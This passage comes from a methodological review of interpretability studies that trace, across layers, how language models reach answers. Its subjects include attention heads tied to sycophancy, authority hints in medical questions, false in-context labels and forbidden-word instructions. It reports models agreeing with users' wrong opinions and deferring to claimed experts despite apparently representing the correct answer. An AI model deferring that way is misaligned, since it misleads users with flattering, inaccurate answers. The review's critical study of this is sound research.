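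Sun and colleagues also filtered their data heavily. They began with 131 questions that all four models answered correctly, then kept only cases where the model switched to the promoted answer and the top option led by at least 0.10 in probability both before and after the switch. For Llama, this left 277 of 1,179 question-appeal pairs, from 64 questions. They report that persuasion makes the head's output jump sharply from one option to another, with no gradual loss of confidence, but discarding near-ties makes such jumps more likely to appear.

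### Heads shared with lying

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) reports that silencing 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%. Silencing Chen and colleagues' opinion heads lowers it instead.

The choice of pairs explains most of the apparent contradiction. Pandey compared prompts in which the user's opinion was wrong with prompts in which it was right. Both contain an opinion, so the comparison isolates the effect of whether that opinion is true. Pandey then ranked the heads by how much their outputs differed between the two prompts, and did the same for plain true and false statements. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings.

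These heads therefore seem to detect errors, and without them the model has less information to counter the user's claim. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness rather than the opinion. Both studies include Gemma-2-9B, so someone could check directly whether the two sets of heads overlap.

Pandey argues that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, because silencing them hardly changed accuracy on factual statements. Accuracy went from 69% to 70% in Gemma-2-2B and from 68.5% to 67.5% in Qwen2.5-32B. The third example, Qwen3-8B, stayed at 50%, which is chance level on a balanced true-or-false test, so its result isn't evidence for or against the claim.

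The study's range of model sizes is valuable because most other evidence here stops at 14 billion parameters. Silencing the heads no longer worked reliably at 70 billion, which Pandey attributes to redundancy, but removing one direction from the vectors of Llama-3.3-70B raised agreement by 27 percentage points. Before this intervention, the model agreed with wrong opinions only 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for its predecessor, Llama-3.1-70B, yet the overlap between the rankings was almost the same in both models. Training had evidently reduced the behaviour without removing the shared heads.

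### Whether it matters who holds the opinion

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that claimed expertise matters a great deal, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it hardly matters. They added wrong hints to medical licensing questions, attributing the same suggested answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The drop was smaller for each lower rank, and the first-year student's hint had almost no effect.

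The size of the drop is hard to determine because the reported baseline is inconsistent. Joswin and colleagues say they measured accuracy on questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%, but they give a baseline of roughly 60%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking of the four sources.

They offer several reasons for the disagreement. Wang and colleagues described users by skill level rather than recognised title, and often paired them with questions outside their subject, such as a machine learning junior with a biology question. Their users also spoke in the first person ("I am a professor"), while the medical hints reported someone else's view and came after the question. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) tested placement separately. Moving a claim from before the question to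 after it increased agreement in all five models, but by at most 9.9 percentage points, so placement alone can't explain such a large gap.

Wang and colleagues' own appendix contains better evidence on the role of grammatical person. It lists how often each model agreed with beginners and advanced users when the opinion was in the first person and when it was in the third:

| Model | "I", beginner (%) | "I", advanced (%) | "They", beginner (%) | "They", advanced (%) |
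|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

With third-person prompts, all four instruction-tuned models agreed more with advanced users than with beginners, by 6 to 11 percentage points. The three base models showed no such pattern. So the claim that expertise has a negligible effect holds, at best, when users describe themselves. Even there, Pythia's agreement rose by 7.2 points, more than the maximum of 4.4 that Wang and colleagues state. Joswin and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models and third-person hints, the combination that produced an effect in the earlier data.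 Titles and matching subjects may well have made the effect larger.

#### The same layer again

Joswin and colleagues also used the logit lens to find the layer where the answer hinted at by an authority overtakes the correct one. They picked the first layer from which the hinted answer stays ahead by at least 0.05 in probability. This was layer 17 for Llama, 28 for Gemma and 29 for Qwen.

For Llama and Gemma, these are the same layers where Chen and colleagues' logit lens first showed a clear answer when the prompt contained no opinion, so they probably have no special connection to authority. Any answer first becomes readable there, and a physician's hint can't appear as a letter before that. The claim that authority has no measurable effect in earlier layers likewise covers only what the lens can measure.

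For their causal test, Joswin and colleagues subtracted each question's last-position vector without the hint from the one with the physician's hint, then added the difference back to the run without the hint. This changed 63% to 82% of the answers to the hinted option. But at the last position, the sum is

$$h^{\text{plain}} + (h^{\text{physician}} - h^{\text{plain}}) = h^{\text{physician}}$$

which is an ordinary activation swap. It shows that the answer is mostly present at the last position by that layer, as Chen and colleagues' sweep would lead us to expect.

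Adding the average difference over all questions changed at most 7% of answers. Joswin and colleagues conclude that there is no general "trust this source" direction to subtract. But an average over hints for A, B, C and D would also fail because the parts that favour different letters largely cancel. Averaging separately for each hinted letter, or using layers before retrieval, would test the conclusion more fairly.

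A similar problem affects their claim that the hint erases the correct answer. They trained probes on runs without hints, then found that accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% on questions where the physician's hint had changed the model's answer. When the model is right, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to output, so the probes may have learned to detect the upcoming output rather than the correct answer. A probe trained on the hinted runs could show whether the correct answer is still recoverable.

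### The best layer to read and the best layer to change

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. They found that the layer with the most accurate probe was not the best place to intervene, so the readouts did not identify the layers that mattered.

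Probes for the preference were most accurate at layer 26, at 99.2%. Steering, done by adding a multiple of a probe-derived vector, worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22 it raised the likelihood of long-term completions relative to short-term ones by a factor of about 3.4. The effect dropped sharply from layer 23 onwards and was weak at layer 26. Steering slightly harder than the strongest useful setting degraded the text.

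The patching experiments suggest why a push at layer 22 affects the choice more than a push at layer 26. Of all the attention and multilayer perceptron components, the attention part of layer 24 had the largest effect on the choice. Layer 24 can act on a push at layer 22, but a push at layer 26 comes too late. By then the preference is easy to read because the model has already used it. Scale could also explain some of the difference, because vectors tend to grow with depth, making a push of the same size relatively weaker in later layers.

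Layer 24's connection to time is less clear. In the same Qwen model, Sun and colleagues found that both heads that copied the chosen option were in layer 24. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal placed Qwen3-4B's decision layer at 25, which is the same layer if they counted from 1. Rios-Sialer and colleagues themselves found that layer 24 also contributes when the model only has to classify a time horizon. The simplest explanation is that the layer helps select an answer whatever the question is about. Repeating the patching experiment on choices unrelated to time would show how much of the effect is specific to time.

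The opposite mismatch is also possible. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as forming the past tense, can work even when the logit lens can't decode them. Patching was a better guide, since the layers where swaps recovered the most accuracy largely overlapped with those where steering worked best.

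## Preferences that reverse between early and late layers

Some preference trajectories favour one answer in the middle layers and another at the end. Such a curve looks like a change of mind, but a readout can produce one even if the question's content favours the same answer at every layer. In this invented example, D is the correct answer to one question and B to another, and the readout has a bias towards B that fades with depth:

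| D minus B at layer | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of content when D is correct | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Readout bias | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Curve when D is correct | −1.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Curve when B is correct | −1.7 | −1.6 | −1.7 | −2.0 |

Only the curve for the first question changes sign. Half the difference between the two curves equals the effect of the content, which never reverses. A fading bias like this is quite plausible, since the logit lens is exact at the last layer and any bias it has must disappear by then.

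To show that a reversal comes from the model and not from a bias in the measurement, researchers need either a comparison that would reveal the bias or an intervention that changes the output as the curve predicts. A reversal also requires an earlier preference. The user-opinion case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't qualify, because no answer was readable when the opinion reached the last position. A switch from the letters A–D to the labels used in the prompt doesn't qualify either, because the answer itself doesn't change.

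### False examples

The idea that a network can reach the right answer and then lose it predates today's language models. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached extra classifiers to the middle layers of image-recognition networks. They said a network overthinks when it reaches a correct prediction before the last layer, and they called the overthinking destructive when the final prediction is wrong.

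This definition is easy to meet by chance, because one layer with the right answer is enough. Ten independent random guesses between two answers would include at least one right guess 99.9% of the time. Comparing accuracy over many questions at one fixed layer avoids this problem. Halawi and colleagues did this for language models that had seen correctly or falsely labelled examples.

They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets, which covered sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, inference and topics. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the accuracy curves for correct and false examples separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, by the half-gap rule. After that, accuracy with false examples fell. The table shows the average accuracy with false examples for three models, before and after removing parts of the later layers:

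| Model | Full model (%) | No late layers (%) | No late attention (%) | No late multilayer perceptrons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

Removing every layer after layer 16 is the same as applying the logit lens at layer 16, so the second column of figures isn't independent evidence for the reversal. The next column is much better evidence, because the late multilayer perceptrons still run and the model produces its own output, yet GPT-J improves by the same ten points. Late attention is therefore what hurts GPT-J's performance.

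The evidence is weaker for the other two models. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so GPT-NeoX's changes could easily be noise. The choice of layer may partly explain the weaker results. The table's figures for GPT-NeoX come from a cut after layer 32, but a cut after layer 27 outperformed the full model on 14 of 16 datasets. Llama-2-7B did better on every dataset when cut after layer 19.

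False examples did more than half of their harm to GPT-J's accuracy by layer 16, before the layers that "overthink", so the late layers don't simply overturn a correct answer. With correct examples, accuracy was 64.0% without the late layers and 65.5% with them. The gap in accuracy between correct and false examples was 16 points at layer 16 and 28 points at the end.

#### Ruling out a label bias

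Halawi and colleagues also guarded against a constant preference for one label. For a two-label task, they counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median over the dataset. If a readout gives "positive" a probability of about 0.8 for every review, only reviews that push it above 0.8 count as positive, so the constant preference has no effect. Without this calibration, the early layers gave noisier results, but accuracy still peaked before the last layer on most datasets.

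The wording of the prompt mattered more. Fifteen formats were tested on one set of film reviews. With false examples, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten formats but not in four others, so testing only one of those four would have shown no reversal. The remaining format worked badly even with correct examples.

With the labels "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", the middle layers did no better than chance. This is unsurprising, because a model can learn which letter means positive only from the examples. The result suggests that in the original task, the middle layers contribute the ordinary association between a good review and the word "positive", which false examples have not yet overcome.

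#### The heads that copy false labels

To find the cause, they looked for attention heads that attend to the labels of similar examples. If the earlier examples call tomatoes, garlic and kale a "sport", such a head attends to those three labels when the new item is a beet. Its score is

$$PM = a_{\text{same}} - \frac{a_{\text{other}}}{n-1}$$

where $a_{\text{same}}$ is the attention it gives to labels after examples of the same class, $a_{\text{other}}$ is the attention to all other labels, and $n$ is the number of classes. With three classes, a head that gives 0.6 to the same class and 0.2 to the others scores 0.5. A head that gives 0.3 to each class scores 0.

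Setting the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by 38.9% on average, and lowered accuracy with correct examples by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads on a separate toy dataset, so the selection doesn't explain the improvement on the 14 real datasets. Removing the same heads narrowed the gap by 31.5% for random labels but only 15.1% when half the labels were correct.

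Measured with the logit lens, the outputs of these five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with an average difference of −0.04 for random sets of five heads.

Late attention was also responsible in the negation study by Zhou and colleagues, but their results show that a lens can greatly understate its role. In Llama-3.1, disabling late attention raised accuracy on negated prompts by 17 points, while reading the answer from the best layer with the logit lens raised it by only 3. Disabling attention outperformed the lens in all six models. The lens also skips the late multilayer perceptrons, which may be useful, and it may read the middle layers inaccurately.

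### Examples with only one label

A more extreme version of the false-example test produces a more dramatic but less convincing curve. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested models with eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks:". Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of these items right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

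In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly 100% of items at layers 9 to 11, with either set of labels. That share then fell to 0% by layer 14 when every example said "cat", and to 49% when the labels were balanced. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and later layers override it.

Every item in this measurement describes a dog, so a readout that favours "dog" at layers 9 to 11 regardless of the item would also score 100%. This explanation is hard to dismiss because accuracy also halves with the balanced prompts, which contain nothing misleading. Liu argues that comparing the prompts controls for bias, since both use the same lens and the same answer. Subtraction does remove the bias, but it leaves a difference of about zero at layers 9 to 11, which is no evidence that the model has recognised a dog. Applying the lens to descriptions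 of cats at the same layers would show whether the readout has this bias.

Liu also copied attention outputs from the balanced run into the all-"cat" run. Copying them at five layers recovered 89% of the difference in the output. Three of those layers (7, 9 and 10) come before the curve falls, so the labels influence the answer earlier than the reversal suggests. Copying them at all 16 layers necessarily recovered 100%, because both runs end with the same item and differ at the last position only in their attention outputs.

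The behavioural result doesn't depend on any of this. When the labels were a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", models gave these five words 42% to 67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. The effect therefore doesn't require repeating one false label. The models seem to restrict their answers to the labels in the prompt, which goes further than the copying from similar examples that Halawi and colleagues describe.

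### Tempting wrong answers

The reversal can also go the other way, from a wrong answer to the right one. Hu and colleagues looked for this in 18 base language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. They expected questions with a tempting wrong answer to produce a preference for that answer in early layers and for the correct one in late layers. For the capital of Illinois, the preference would shift from Chicago to Springfield.

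Their change-of-mind measure captures the size of the early preference. Let $s_\ell$ be the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one at layer $\ell$, and let $m$ be its lowest value at any layer. Then

$$\text{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \geq 0 \\ \min(0, s_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

If Chicago's largest lead at any layer is 3 and Springfield leads by 2 at the final layer, $m$ is −3 and the measure is $0 - (-3) = 3$. The measure would still be 3 if Springfield led by 10 at the final layer.

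The name is a little misleading, because the preferred answer doesn't have to change. If Chicago's lead shrinks from 3 to 1 and Springfield never overtakes it, the measure is still $-1 - (-3) = 2$. One badly read layer can also inflate the measure, since $m$ is the lowest value at any layer, and this is more likely in models with more layers.

#### Where the effect appears

On average, the measure was higher for questions with a tempting rival when the task was recalling a capital, choosing between two named cities, or classifying animals. In the animal task, a whale has a tempting rival because people may mistake this mammal for a fish, while a salmon is obviously a fish. There was no such effect for gender stereotypes or for syllogisms, where the tempting answer matches what people already believe instead of what follows logically. Time to decision was also generally longer for questions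 with a rival.

Model size made a large difference on questions about capitals. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the tempting wrong answer throughout. OLMo-2 13B favoured it in the middle layers and the correct answer at the end, and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct answer throughout. On questions without a tempting wrong answer, all three models favoured the correct answer throughout.

Medium-sized models tended to have the highest average change-of-mind scores, whether or not there was a tempting wrong answer. Competition from such an answer can't explain the high scores in cases without one. Either these models have some other early preference that later layers correct, or the lens is less accurate on their middle layers.

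#### Common words as an alternative explanation

A more serious problem is that the tempting wrong answer is always the most populous city, so its name is probably more common in text than the capital's. For France, the more common name is Paris, the correct answer. A readout that favours common words in middle layers would show an early lead for the wrong answer in the first group and for the correct answer in the second, which is what Hu and colleagues report.

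The two tasks without the effect fit this explanation well. The answers are "man" and "woman" in one task and "valid" and "invalid" in the other, and both groups of questions in each task use the same two words. A bias towards one word would therefore tend to raise the score in both groups. But these tasks also require more reasoning than recalling a capital, so the words may not be the reason for the difference.

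*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* gives some reason to doubt the common-word explanation. Very common words dominated the top guesses in early layers under the tuned lens. But under the logit lens, which Hu and colleagues used, most of the early top guesses came from outside the thousand most common tokens, probably because there are tens of thousands of these less common tokens. This result covers only the top-ranked word, however, and a lens could still favour "Chicago" over "Springfield" further down the ranking.

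A simple control would be to compare the same two names after "The capital of Texas is". If Chicago leads by 3 at some layer in the Illinois prompt and by 2.5 at the same layer in the Texas prompt, only 0.5 of the lead is specific to Illinois. A lead of 0 in the Texas prompt would make the early preference for Chicago much more credible.

The workshop paper that preceded this study needs such a control even more. In *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, Hu and Franke took puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and added statements meant to encourage deeper or shallower thinking. They found that early layers preferred the tempting answer even when the model eventually gave the correct one. If that early preference appears with both kinds of prompt, comparing them can't show whether it comes from the puzzle or from the lens.

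#### Predicting how people respond

Hu and colleagues then asked whether the shape of the curves predicts how difficult people find the questions. They recorded every keystroke as 56 people typed the capitals, and had another 41 choose between two cities. For the animals, they used existing recordings of mouse movements from 108 people, whose cursors could drift towards the wrong category before reaching the right one.

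Their baseline predicted each human measure from the model's final layer alone, using its uncertainty, its confidence in the correct answer and its preference between the two candidates. They then added one measure from the whole curve, such as the change-of-mind score, and checked whether the prediction improved enough to justify the extra term. It did for many combinations of model, task and human measure. Using a middle layer as the baseline supported the same conclusion. For many other combinations, the predictions explained almost none of the variation, and larger models did better on some tasks and worse on others.

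This is better evidence than the average curves, because a readout error unrelated to the questions shouldn't predict which ones people find hard. For the capitals, all the human data came from questions with a tempting rival, so differences between the two groups of questions can't explain the result either. But the wrong city's fame still could, because a very famous city may slow people down and also have a common name that the lens favours. Adding the frequency of both names to the baseline would test this.

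Hu and colleagues obtained similar results with a tuned lens for the models that had one, but the comparison they present is about predicting human responses. It doesn't answer the objection because it doesn't show whether the early preference for Chicago also appears with the tuned lens.

### Forbidden words

The strongest evidence for a reversal in a recent model comes from *Semantic Gravity Wells*, which studies instructions not to use a particular word. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to answer each of 2,500 questions in one word, once without a restriction and once with an instruction such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer."

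The model broke the rule more often when the word was the natural answer. It used the forbidden word in 5% of sampled answers when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was at least 0.8. For the mechanistic analysis, a run counted as a success if the model's most likely answer avoided the word. The table gives the final probability of the word's first token for questions where the word was a very likely answer:

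| Outcome with the instruction | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (438 questions) | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Success (465 questions) | 0.93 | 0.22 |

The layers are numbered 0 to 27. In the logit lens, the word's probability stays near zero up to layer 21 and then rises, whether or not the prompt forbids the word. When the prompt forbids it, the probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls in successful runs, but keeps rising in failed runs.

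The definition of success guarantees that the groups end far apart, but not that the word's reading first rises in runs that end up avoiding it. A general readout bias is also unlikely to be the cause. If the lens exaggerated the word at layer 25, the reading should also fall afterwards in runs without the instruction, but it doesn't. The instruction mentions the word, which could raise its early reading, but failed runs contain the same mention and show no fall.

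#### Swapping in the unrestricted run

The swaps support the timing. At each layer, *Semantic Gravity Wells* replaced the last position's vector with the one from the run without the instruction. In successful runs, this raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 swap comes after the final layer, so 0.38 is the full difference between the two outputs.

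Less than a fifth of the instruction's effect had therefore reached the last position's vector by layer 25, so the last two layers must supply most of it using information from other positions. Both the lens and the swaps indicate that the model's preference shifts away from the forbidden word almost at the end of the network.

In failed runs, the same swap lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, as if the instruction had made the word more likely. This average combines two groups of failures. When the word was originally unlikely, the instruction raised its probability by 0.41 on average. When the word was already very likely, the instruction lowered its probability by 0.19, which wasn't enough to prevent failure. The swap experiment sampled equally from five ranges of original probability, so the first group made up a much larger share of its failures than of failures in general.

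#### Does the last layer suppress the word?

*Semantic Gravity Wells* estimated how much each part of the last layer adds to the forbidden word's logit. In runs where the model successfully avoided a very likely word, attention contributed −1.2 and the multilayer perceptron +9.7, so the layer still raised the word's logit by about 8.5. In failures, the figures were −0.8 and +12.4. "Suppression" may therefore be the wrong description of what the last layer does.

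The forbidden word's probability can fall only if other words gain more than it does, or if the layer's large output shrinks the word's earlier lead when the model rescales the vector. The probability alone doesn't show which of these happened. The logit difference between the forbidden word and the word the model writes instead, along with each word's logit, would be more useful here.

Reading the residual stream more often can help locate such a fall. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, applies the logit lens twice in every layer, just before attention and just before the multilayer perceptron. If an answer's score falls between two consecutive readings, only the component between them can have caused it.

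#### Errors in the first version

These results come from a revised paper. The first version applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, where an error is most harmful to a study of late reversals. The same mistake distorted the early results of Ruscio and Thompson. The first version's swap code also reused stored states that earlier swaps had altered. The revision reran all the experiments and checked on every prompt that the last lens reading matched the model's output.

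The revision also removed the false explanation that the model failed because it paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not". The model did this in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes.

### Prompts designed to reduce sycophancy

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, found a different kind of middle-layer swing while searching for prompts that make models less sycophantic. They computed a direction in the model's vectors that separates sycophantic examples from others, then searched for eight-token prompts that move the vector away from this direction at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

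Their two methods, RESGA and SAEGA, differ in how they build the direction. RESGA takes the average difference between the two sets of vectors. SAEGA first breaks the vectors into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time, and uses the 20 most relevant ones. The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish, but prompts from either method reduced the share of questions on which Llama preferred the sycophantic answer from 72.5% to about 50%. As Saini and colleagues note, random choice would also give 50%, so the result doesn't show that the model judged the questions on their merits.

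Saini and colleagues plotted the logit of A minus the logit of B at each layer. Without an added prompt, A's lead grew gradually and then rose sharply in the later layers. SAEGA prompts kept the difference near zero at every layer, while RESGA prompts pushed it strongly towards B in the middle layers. They interpret the RESGA curve as overcorrection by a less stable method.

That interpretation assumes that A stands for sycophancy, which is hard to check because the sycophantic answer is often labelled A. Some RESGA prompts also contain a stray "b", which Saini and colleagues suspect the model copies, so the dip towards B may reflect a copied letter. The prompt search could also cause the dip directly. If the sycophancy direction partly encodes the letter A, a prompt chosen to move the vector away from that direction will lower A's score near layer 25, regardless of how the model processes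 the user's opinion.

Swapping the two labels would separate these explanations. If the prompt moves the curve by −2 whether the sycophantic answer is A or B, it pushes the model toward the letter B. If it moves the curve by −2 when the sycophantic answer is A but by +2 when that answer is B, it pushes the model away from the sycophantic answer. The flat SAEGA curve needs the same test and a check of individual questions, because strong preferences for A on some questions and for B on others can average to zero.

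### How well the studies exclude a readout artefact

The five studies differ less in their lenses than in their controls, since all of them rely mainly on the logit lens:

| Study | Comparison | Intervention on the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | Correct examples, with each label calibrated | Removing late attention or five chosen heads | Large effect in GPT-J, small in two other models |
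| Liu | Balanced labels | Copying attention outputs between runs | Middle layers scored only on descriptions of dogs |
| Hu and colleagues | Questions without a tempting rival | None | Different answer words in the two groups of capitals |
| *Semantic Gravity Wells* | Same question without the instruction | Swapping the last position's vector at every layer | One model, and no curve for the rival word |
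| Saini and colleagues | Same question without the added prompt | None that tests the dip | Letter and sycophancy not separated |

All five studies include a comparison prompt, but the comparison is only useful if it could reveal a problem with the lens. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the values for the unrestricted runs would have fallen after layer 25 if the lens were at fault. The values for Liu's balanced prompts did fall, which should have counted as a warning about the middle-layer readings.

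The interventions also have to test the reversal itself. Removing late attention from GPT-J tests whether the late layers lower accuracy, and the swaps in Qwen test when the forbidden word loses its lead. Liu's copying experiment shows that the labels act through attention, but this would be true even if "dog" had never been the model's answer at layer 9, so it does not test the reversal. For the capitals, the experiment still needed is to disable the late layers' attention and multilayer perceptrons separately in OLMo-2 13B and see whether the model then answers "Chicago".

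## Answers that form at earlier positions or in written reasoning

A curve at the last position follows one token's vector through the layers, so it can miss an answer in two ways. First, the relevant information may stay at an earlier token until attention moves it, so the curve stays flat while the model is already processing the question. Second, the model may write hundreds of tokens before it answers. A curve measured at the end of the prompt may then be too early to show the answer, while one measured just before the answer may only reflect a conclusion the text already states.

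### A grid of positions and layers

A model's vectors can be laid out in a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer, with the first layer at the bottom. Each cell holds a token's vector after that layer. Because positions can't draw on later ones, a change in one cell can affect only higher cells in the same column or in columns to its right. The curves discussed so far mostly come from the rightmost column.

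In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) built a viewer for this grid and traced an answer through the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the "Dallas" column, "Texas" was among the J-lens's top five words from layer 6. In the next and last column, "Texas" entered the top five 17 layers later, at layer 23, and "Austin" at layer 26. Across 25 such questions, the state first appeared in the J-lens readings at the city's name at a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. A grid of logit-lens readings would therefore have missed the early step, as would J-lens readings of the last column alone.

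Zahedi and colleagues confirmed the route by running the same question about Oakland and copying single cells from that run into the Dallas run. Copying the city's cell changed the answer only up to layer 24, while copying the last token's cell changed it only from layer 25 onward. A sweep of the last position alone would have suggested that nothing relevant happened before layer 25.

They also replaced only the "Texas" direction with the "California" direction. This produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs when done at the city's name, but in at most 8% when done at the last position. They conclude that the model doesn't use the state at the last position, even though it is readable there. But in the Dallas example, the edit at the last position made the model answer "California", so the edit may have been strong enough to hide any effect on the choice of capital.

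One exception was the prompt asking for the capital of the country containing a city. The capital usually became readable at the last position no later than the country did, so the model may have memorised a direct link from city to capital.

### Swapping columns between two versions of a model

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used the grid to compare a base model with the assistant post-trained from it on the same prompt. The study covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The two main tasks were to judge whether a German text was by a human or an AI, and whether a negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", was true.

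Laubrock measured how well each model's log-odds separated the two classes:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

For authorship, AUC is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher preference for "AI" than a random human text, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A $d'$ of 0 means chance performance, 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 76%, and a negative value means that the model tends to give human texts the higher preference for "AI". A constant bias towards one answer doesn't affect $d'$.

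Probes two thirds of the way through the network separated the authorship classes well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The $d'$ of the models' answers was mostly near or below zero, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average. However, classifiers that used only word frequencies did about as well as the probes or better, so the probe results show that the cues were available but don't establish that the models identified who wrote the texts.

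Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, where 4.54 is the highest measurable $d'$:

| Model | Probe, base | Answer, base | Answer, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

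The probes were perfectly accurate in every base model, but four of the six models answered much less accurately than their vectors would have allowed. The Gemma figures are less reliable because those base models put at most about a quarter of their probability on "True" and "False".

#### Where the two versions differ

Laubrock then copied vectors between the versions, one layer and one group of columns at a time. The groups were the text, the instruction before it, and everything after it. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, which both have 32 layers, the second version was the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies.

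On the textbook summaries, fine-tuning lowered Apertus's $d'$ from 0.43 to −0.04. Giving the fine-tuned version the base model's layer-16 vectors for the text left $d'$ at −0.11, while giving it the vectors for the positions after the text raised $d'$ to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. In both models, the difference was in the positions after the text from layer 14 onwards.

The models differed at lower layers. In OLMo 2, the text columns had no effect at any layer. In Apertus, putting the fine-tuned version's text vectors into the base model at layers 2 to 12 transferred 22% to 46% of the difference, and putting the base model's vectors into the fine-tuned version also had an effect.

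The authorship results are hard to use as a basis for further work. The differences between versions are small, and OLMo 2 was below chance in both. Some swaps also overshot. Swapping in the fine-tuned version's vectors at positions after the text lowered the Apertus base model to −0.42, far below the fine-tuned model's own −0.04. Other researchers can't repeat the tests on the same texts because the newspaper articles are confidential, the textbook summaries are under copyright, and nobody has yet asked the students who wrote the chat messages for permission to publish them.

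The negated statements are public and the effects are much larger. The table shows how much of the improvement from fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model gained from each group of columns:

| Layer | Statement (%) | After the statement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 36 |
| 12 | 82 | 37 |
| 14 | 67 | 52 |
| 16 | 33 | 97 |

The improvement appears first at the statement's token positions and then at later positions. The last position by itself carried the improvement only from layer 20 onward, so a study limited to that position would have placed the change about eight layers too late.

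Fine-tuning seems to have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the improved version. The question came first in the original prompt, so it could have affected how the model processed the statement. But when Laubrock put the statement first, the statement's vectors still transferred 75% of the improvement at layer 12.

In the other three models examined this way, the statement's vectors transferred less of the improvement, at most 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma 3 4B, however, copying the base model's statement vectors into the post-trained version at layer 11 lowered its $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09, so the improved vectors were nearly indispensable even though they weren't enough to repair the base model. In Gemma 3 12B, the columns before the statement carried 90% of the improvement at layer 16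 of 48.

From about the middle of the network, the columns after the statement carried the improvement in all four models. The improvement may still have arisen in the statement's own columns, because by that depth the later columns have already collected information from the statement, and a swap transfers everything they have collected. Replacing the statement's vectors at every layer up to a given depth would help show where the improvement arose, but Laubrock didn't run this test.

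### When the model writes before it answers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and ordinary chat models do so on request. Each new token adds a column to the grid. Later reasoning can't affect the question's columns, so any answer readable in them must come from the question alone.

Zahedi and colleagues looked for such answers in Gemma-3-4B-it, using 258 questions that it answered correctly when asked to think step by step. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first in any cell before the reasoning began:

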